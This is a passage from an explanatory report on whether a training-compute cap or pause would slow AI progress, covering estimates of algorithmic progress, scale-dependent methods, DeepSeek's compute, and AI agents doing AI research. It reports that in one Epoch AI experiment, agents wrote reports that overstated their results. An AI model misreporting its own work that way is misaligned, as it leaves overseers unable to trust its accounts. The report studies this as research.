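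Researchers can sometimes spot a scale-dependent method in a small experiment. The 20–50× estimate for the Transformer comes from its inventors' original translation tests, which were tiny by current standards. Mixture of experts is harder to spot this way because its largest gains appear in models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Researchers could still test it under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but not under one at GPT-2's level.

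Methods that help only above the cap would be harder to develop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that when compute is limited, researchers have no incentive to look for such methods and could not confirm that they worked. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more training compute and finds that technical progress has its largest effects in less advanced models. The analysis covers only a few benchmarks and excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If its findings hold more widely, a cap would slow progress at the frontier considerably, while researchers would keep making smaller models better and cheaper.

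### DeepSeek and chip scarcity

DeepSeek looks like a natural test of how much research can be done with few chips. US export controls restrict the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, yet DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that algorithms can make up for a shortage of hardware, though they acknowledge that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

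V3's training run was cheap, but DeepSeek had substantial compute for research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2023 interview that the hedge fund behind the company had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began, according to the encyclopedia article *Liang Wenfeng*. Together, those chips are roughly 400 times as fast as the eight H100s in Barnett's strict cap, and three times as fast as the hardware Barnett projects for the median innovation in 2028. At full speed, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks.

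DeepSeek's inventions also took substantial compute. Barnett's list has five, including multi-head latent attention. Four of them took between 9 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP each, so a limit of 10^22 FLOP per project would have ruled them out. All five together took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives for training DeepSeek-R1, the company's first well-known reasoning model.

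According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors at a 2026 meeting that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and that the company could also "acquire some noncompliant chips". The comments were in a leaked transcript that Bloomberg had not verified, but Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a later funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of them. TBPN Digest (2026) relays a Reuters report in which a US official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the controls ban.

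Liang considered DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) finds this reasonable for running models, but estimates that large-scale training takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one Nvidia GB300. On that basis, DeepSeek's chips would do the training work of 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. That is very little compared with the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, but still far more than a strict research cap would allow.

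In a transcript translated by Momentum Works, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says that exploratory research "needs very few" chips and that "what it needs is ideas". ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek researchers can spend about half their time on projects they choose, as long as compute is available. Yet *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang also blames a lack of computing power, not talent, for China's lag of six to 18 months behind the United States. The two views are compatible if exploring ideas takes much less compute than turning them into a leading model.

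DeepSeek also had help that a worldwide pause would remove. Other companies kept scaling up, and DeepSeek could learn from their results. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several laboratories, including DeepSeek, produced their own within months. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is often called distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make training several times more efficient. During a pause, developers could still copy from the models that existed when it began, but nobody would be producing stronger ones.

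DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a laboratory can do important research with a tenth of its rivals' compute. It provides little evidence about what researchers could do with a thousandth, or how they would fare if nobody else were training larger models.

### Would a cap push researchers towards new ideas?

Some people expect a cap to speed up algorithmic research, because developers who can no longer improve their models by making them bigger would have to find better methods. Peter Barnett thinks that strong caps could shift research towards innovations that are cheap to develop and useful in small systems. A cap would also make it cheaper to train the best model the law allows, so universities and small companies could compete at the legal frontier, mostly on algorithms.

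Epoch AI gives another reason to expect this. A company about to start a huge training run has a lot to lose if an untested method fails, so it may prefer a familiar one. Laboratories with less compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, had to design its LongCat 2.0 model around the limited memory of the Chinese chips it used. According to Cunningham, the company adopted sparse attention and replaced some of the calculation with stored data. The model performs below the leading systems, but it is an example of engineers adapting their methods to a shortage.

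Epoch AI nonetheless thinks that laboratories with more compute probably find new methods faster. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Large laboratories can test more ideas, check whether they still work at scale, and pay more for talented researchers. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because these companies also had more money and staff. Neither company faced a cap that also stopped all its rivals from scaling.

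A pause could slow research in ways other than cutting the revenue that pays for it. The AI systems that help researchers would improve more slowly, and some discoveries may require training a very large model and seeing what it does.

A cap would probably free only a modest amount of compute for research, because companies already use most of their development compute for things other than final training runs. Based on Denain and Wu's shares, if each company cancelled its final runs and spent the money on other research, its budget for that research would rise by 11% at OpenAI, 14% at Z.ai and 29% at MiniMax. A cap might also free compute from experiments above the limit, but companies would still want to train their best legal models. The main change would therefore have to come from researchers working on different problems, and nobody has measured how many now work on scaling or how productive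 they would be on other problems.

A compute cap seems more likely to change the direction of algorithmic research than to speed it up. Researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work in training runs under the cap, and a limit like 10^25 FLOP would leave them enough compute to test many of them. How much their discoveries would add to the overhang depends on how far the cap is below the frontier.

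## How fast does software progress cut the compute needed, and does it depend on larger runs?

The three-year example used a software gain of 3× a year, which comes from a study of models published up to 2023. Other estimates now range from about 1.6× to 60× a year. If the law capped training runs at a hundredth of the largest one before the pause, legal models would take about ten years to match the old ones at the lowest rate and just over a year at the highest. The estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things.

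### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers state the rate of software progress as a yearly factor or a halving time. If software improves 3× a year, the compute needed for a given result halves every 7.6 months. Developers seldom train the same model twice, once with old methods and once with new ones, so researchers usually have to infer the rate from existing models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on the same standard texts. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error *L* to its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

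***L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β**

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, and looked for the yearly increases that best fitted the results. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate for compute. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. People usually round this to 3× a year. The estimate covers only pre-training.

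Some developers have better software than others in any given year, but the method assumes they are all equal. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also collect the most data, the formula attributes some of the gains from their methods to the data and underestimates software progress. It overestimates progress if developers with better methods use less data because they need less. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second.

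Whitfill suspects the real error made progress look too fast. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Taken at face value, the difference means Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate about ninefold. Because growth rates compound, a ninefold cut would turn 3× a year into about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first pass and lists other possible reasons for the mismatch, so 1.13× is better read as a sign that the 3× estimate is fragile than as a competing estimate.

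In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used benchmarks instead of prediction error, combining 38 of them into a single capability scale. They estimated *k*, which measures how much capability a model gains from more compute, and Δ*b*, the yearly rise in capability that compute doesn't explain. The yearly software gain is *e* to the power Δ*b*/*k*, or about 6× with their central values of Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168. But they could estimate *k* only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and using Llama 2 alone gives 4×, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×.

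In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the lead author of both studies, gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. This guess includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out and which has improved a lot since reasoning models appeared. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it unlikely that several different methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence.

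Some estimates may also count hardware gains as software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that software progress was about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, suggests that this figure may include the money saved by adapting training software to new chips. That saving also appears in the chips' price-performance, so anyone who multiplies software progress by price-performance gains to calculate an overhang would then count it twice.

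### Catching up is faster than moving the frontier

The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the paper tracks the least compute that any developer had needed to reach that score. From 2023 to 2025, this minimum fell by about 60× a year on a weighted average and by 16× at the median.

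The results for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, so the average depends on a few extreme cases. One commenter suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated it. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter also noted that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. The author's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

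Even the lower figures are well above 3×, and one comparison shows how that can happen. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute.

Catching up is easier partly because of distillation. Epoch AI describes an early demonstration in which a distilled copy of Google's BERT kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. Followers also know that the result is possible, and often know roughly how the leader achieved it.

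| Estimate | What it covers | Compute needed falls by | Stated range | Time for a run a hundredth the size to match the old frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3× a year | 5 to 14 months per halving | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, by benchmarks | 6× a year | 1× to 50× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10× a year | 2× to 50× | 2 years |
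| MIRI, overall view | Catching up | 20× a year | 2× to 200× | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, highest result | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× a year | 16× at the median | 1.1 years |

Under a cap far below the frontier, progress would follow the faster catch-up rates until legal models matched the best ones from before the pause, then slow to the frontier rate. Distillation adds little to the overhang. It reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, but as Epoch AI notes, it doesn't let a developer go beyond the best model it already has.

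### How much of the gain is better data?

A rate of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released V3. At 10× a year, DeepSeek's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explains part of the difference.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, add synthetic text written by other models, and pay for expert examples of the tasks they care about. But Millidge also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024, citing design changes such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention.

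In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57× a year, which is much less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give.

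Data quality probably matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from seeing only the best text, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat the same documents many times. Patel and Han add that developers made many changes to training recipes to keep large runs from breaking down, not to save compute in small ones.

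A compute cap would do little to stop progress from better data, since companies can hire experts to write training examples without using any compute. Filtering has a limit, however, because most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl. If better data helps less as runs get larger, it would improve the models allowed during a pause more than it would add to the jump afterwards.

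### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Ho's other explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such methods while trying to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see how much it contributes. Most of the modern components they removed from a small Transformer had each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before 2017, which reads text one word at a time. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for mixture of experts, better datasets and better ways of splitting up text raise the total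 to about 76-fold, which still leaves a gap of almost 300-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. In each case, the error above the unavoidable minimum fell as a power of the training compute *C*:

**Transformer: error = 86.2 × *C*^−0.093**

**LSTM: error = 39.7 × *C*^−0.067**

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as runs get larger, so its advantage grows with scale. If a Transformer run becomes ten times larger, an LSTM run has to become about 24 times larger to match it (10 to the power 0.093/0.067), so the Transformer's advantage increases 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9× at a modest level of performance to 29× at a better one. But Transformers with and without the components added since 2017 had almost the same scaling exponent, so those components help by a similar factor at every size.

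A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, a rule known as Kaplan scaling after the paper's lead author. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that models and datasets should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at around 10^20 FLOP. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Chinchilla rule is 3.7 times as efficient at about 10^22 FLOP and roughly 45 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. The mistake wasted little compute until runs became large, which helps to explain why nobody corrected it sooner.

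| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up factors that multiply. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. These figures come from the current version of the paper; earlier versions gave a total of more than 20,000-fold, and some widely read commentary still relies on them.

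Scale dependence can also make software appear to improve when no one is inventing new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* describes a hypothetical case in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made their runs larger until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, a study like the 2024 one would measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

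### Can results from tiny models describe large ones?

Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. They draw conclusions about runs roughly 100,000 times larger than their own. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in an exponent into a very large error in the total.

They tested this by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. If the lines must still match the result measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that requirement, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but most of the lines in this range no longer fit the experiments. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the gain in every version.

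The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues mention a similar case in which one method of adjusting a model's parameters seemed much worse than another until researchers found the right settings for it.

Other work supports the extrapolation up to about 10^19 FLOP. At the size of training runs in 2017, Gundlach and colleagues' lines give the Transformer an advantage of about 77×. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60×, and Sanderson and colleagues 20× to 50× for runs of around 10^19 FLOP. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. Beyond 10^19 FLOP, the result depends on both lines staying straight for another three orders of magnitude.

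Gundlach and colleagues may even have underestimated scale dependence, because they assume that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP, and both gains were still growing with scale.

It is much less clear whether the pattern continues after 2023. Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. Reinforcement learning may depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce what worked, and small models often fail every time. Forethought thinks this is likely but knows of no study that has measured it properly.

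### Would a cap hold for longer than people expect?

Forethought argues that a compute cap is more effective if algorithmic progress depends on larger runs. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it calculates that algorithms improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 counting the growth in training runs, but would have improved only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. In the second case, the compute needed would have halved about every 13 months, compared with roughly 8 months in Ho and colleagues' estimate. At the slower rate, it would take more than seven years before a run a hundredth the size of the old maximum could match it, so governments would have less reason to restrict research in addition to compute.

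A separate comparison gives much the same rate. Nanochat, an open-source training program, can train a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, about 1/600 of what OpenAI spent in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes about 6× of this saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold gain over seven years means the compute needed halved every 13 months. The essay attributes 8× of that gain to better data, though this figure is a guess.

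The true rate at constant compute could be slower still. In the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP over 11 years means the compute needed halved every two and a half years. Most of the progress in Forethought's 13-month figure came from a single invention, the Transformer. If researchers found nothing comparable during a pause, progress would come only from smaller improvements.

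On the other hand, researchers have had many years to find what works at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale opens up new useful methods, which researchers then gradually use up. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would leave them working at a scale that only a few companies have explored, and they might find improvements there faster than they have at 10^18.

The 13-month figure is also based on how well models predict text, while governments would care more about what models can do. MIRI's results show that developers match earlier benchmark scores far more cheaply every year, helped by post-training, better data and distillation. Under a cap well below the frontier, legal models would therefore probably catch up to the frontier much faster than Forethought's rate implies. Forethought's argument is stronger for the period after that, when developers have to make new progress without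 larger runs.

### Methods that wait for larger runs

The same scale dependence that makes a cap more effective can make its end more abrupt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute:

**capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T***

Suppose that *A* and *T* both start at 10, so capability is 100. During a pause, researchers raise *A* to 100, but *T* cannot rise and capability stays at 100. When the pause ends and *T* rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. With the old algorithms, the same increase in compute would have raised it only to 1,000.

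Real methods are less extreme, but the Transformer shows how large the effect can be. If researchers discovered a method during the pause that doubled the efficiency of the largest legal run, and its advantage grew with scale as the Transformer's did, it would make a run 100 times larger about 12 times as efficient.

Researchers who overlooked such a method during the pause would probably recognise its value once large runs resumed. Forethought points out that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that people would soon notice. Forethought uses this argument against AI 2040, a plan to let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while holding back algorithmic progress, but it applies equally to a gradual end to a pause. The phase-out schedules worked out earlier assumed that software would keep improving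 3× a year while the cap rose. If larger legal runs made new methods easier to find and use, software would improve faster than that, and a safe schedule would have to raise the cap more slowly.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because they were planning larger runs. If a long cap changed that incentive, fewer gains would be held back until the cap ended.

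### The three-year example at other rates

The original example assumed 3× a year, which gives a 27-fold software gain over three years. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the gain is 1,000-fold. If the compute needed halves every 13 months, the gain is about 7-fold. The table shows the jump at the end of the pause for each rate, assuming constant spending and the same 2.2-fold hardware gain.

| Software progress | Software gain in three years | Jump after a halt to all training | Jump after a cap at a tenth of the old maximum | Jump after a cap at the old maximum |
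|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 13 months | 7-fold | 15-fold | 15-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 3× a year | 27-fold | 59-fold | 22-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 10× a year | 1,000-fold | 2,200-fold | 22-fold | 2.2-fold |

If potential training compute grows 4.1× a year instead, every jump in the table is about 31 times larger.

After a halt to all training, the size of the jump depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Under a cap at the old maximum, the rate doesn't affect the jump, but it largely determines how much the cap slows progress. If potential training compute grows 4.1× a year, such a cap would allow 62% of ordinary progress if software improves 10× a year, and 31% if the compute needed halves every 13 months. A cap at a tenth of the old maximum falls in between. With software improving 10× a year, models trained under this lower cap would overtake the old ones after one year and have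 100 times their effective compute by the end of the pause. At the 13-month rate, they would still be slightly behind when the pause ended.

The table treats every method as equally useful at all sizes. Suppose everything researchers discovered under a cap at the old maximum became more valuable with scale, as the Transformer did. With constant spending, the first runs after the pause would be only 2.2 times larger, and the jump would rise from 2.2-fold to about 3-fold. If the first runs could be 69 times larger, the new methods would become about five times more valuable, and the jump would rise from 69-fold to about 360-fold. That is close to a worst case, since Gundlach and colleagues found only two strongly scale-dependent changes in 11 years of research, and one of them corrected a mistake.

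## How much research could existing AI systems do during a pause?

Most estimates of software progress describe research done by people, but companies now use their own models for a growing share of that research. Those models would keep running under a cap on training. A company that could not start a large training run could use the idle chips to run more copies of its best model and have them research better training methods. Software might then improve faster during a pause than before it.

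According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, but reassigning even that share could support a lot of extra AI labour. Suppose a company uses 10% of its research chips for its largest training runs, 85% for experiments and 5% for running AI researchers. If a cap stops the large runs and the company gives those chips to the AI researchers, it can run three times as many. Companies are already moving chips in this direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running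 coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Tripling the number of researchers will not necessarily triple the number of discoveries, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how companies change their mix of the two when relative prices change. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits progress.

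The usual formula for research output, with labour *L*, experiment compute *K* and elasticity σ, is:

**output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each, and AI then multiplies its labour while its experiment compute stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output with 10× the labour | Output with 100× the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
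| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5, adding any number of AI researchers could at most double the laboratory's output, whereas at 2.58 a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output 35-fold.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute each company used. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that decade, so the data show how strongly companies shifted from staff to compute.

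The baseline model measures research compute in FLOP. Companies bought far more compute per employee as the price of compute fell, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

The paper's alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models take 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment becomes ten times more expensive. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not replace experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

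The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu note a problem for the baseline model. If it were right, adding the size of the largest training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell sharply. The baseline result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When they used a different method, the elasticity fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

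The alternative model has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate, in Josh You's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), implies that OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over time would, and Whitfill and Wu concede that this could make the alternative estimate "badly wrong".

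Researchers can also learn from training runs much smaller than those of the largest AI models. In the alternative model, a company that can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. If this ability stays constant, it doesn't affect the estimated elasticity. But if AI systems became better than people at extrapolating from small runs, they would ease the bottleneck.

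### What the 2026 papers add

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies settle the matter by giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. In the meantime, it looks for a condition that researchers can check without knowing the elasticity. AI progress would keep accelerating, with no growth in staff or compute, if:

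**return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1**

The paper uses existing data to estimate the return to research at about 1 and the gain in capability from better algorithms at about 6.5, so the remaining factor has to be above 0.15. This means every extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale described earlier, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, a figure the paper describes as very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over those 16 points would be only 9% per point. But this is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising, according to the paper.

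*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways in which better AI helps research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave the pace of research limited by the tasks that people still have to do, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks.

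Tadepalli scores capability and efficiency separately, and anything above 1 is fast enough. Capability scores 3.45 and efficiency 1.07, but both ranges are wide and extend below 1. Both scored above 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model does not include experiment compute, which may be the most important bottleneck.

Both papers assume that companies can immediately use better algorithms to make better AI researchers. A cap at the old maximum still allows this, so the loop continues and users get better models under the cap. A cap far below the maximum interrupts the loop, because new algorithms can't produce a better researcher until models trained under the cap surpass the old ones. Until then, the company has to work with the models it had when the pause began. It can find more efficient ways to run them, or improve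 them through further reinforcement learning if the law has the loophole described earlier, but it can't train a much larger successor.

### What AI researchers can do now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

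The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

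If overall progress became twice as fast, software progress must have become much more than twice as fast. The earlier examples took ordinary progress to be 12.3× a year, which is 3× from software multiplied by 4.1× from larger runs. Twice that pace is 12.3 × 12.3, or about 151× a year. If runs still grow only 4.1× a year, software has to improve about 37× a year. The lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace implies about 8×. Under a cap at a hundredth of the old maximum, legal models would match the old ones in about 15 months at 37× a year and 26 months at 8×, compared with 4.2 years at 3×.

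These figures are rough and would probably not hold during a pause, because Anthropic achieved its speed-up while it could run large experiments and train larger models. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to a pause.

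Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. For this estimate, according to Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) divided the company's model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had Anthropic's own models rate how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals.

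The share of research work that AI does doesn't directly measure how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The amount of code produced can also overstate the speed-up. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if other work takes half of researchers' time and can't be sped up, faster coding can at most double their output.

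AI has done worse in tests of independent research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the published method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method.

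Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar test in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. A post about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), argues that ordinary benchmarks miss this weakness because they test narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

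These failures don't rule out a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people choose the questions and reject the bad answers. Those people would still be there during a pause. The tests cover only three research problems in total, but they suggest that a company could not replace its scientists with thousands of copies of a current model.

### A late pause would start with better researchers

Governments are most likely to accept a pause once AI has alarmed them, and by then it may be very good at research. Tadepalli's model shows how much this could matter. If AI can do a share α of research tasks when the pause begins, and this share then stays fixed, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort by no more than a factor of:

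**(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))**

Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another.

| Share of tasks AI can do when the pause begins | Limit if no task can make up for another (σ = 0) | Limit at Tadepalli's central value (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
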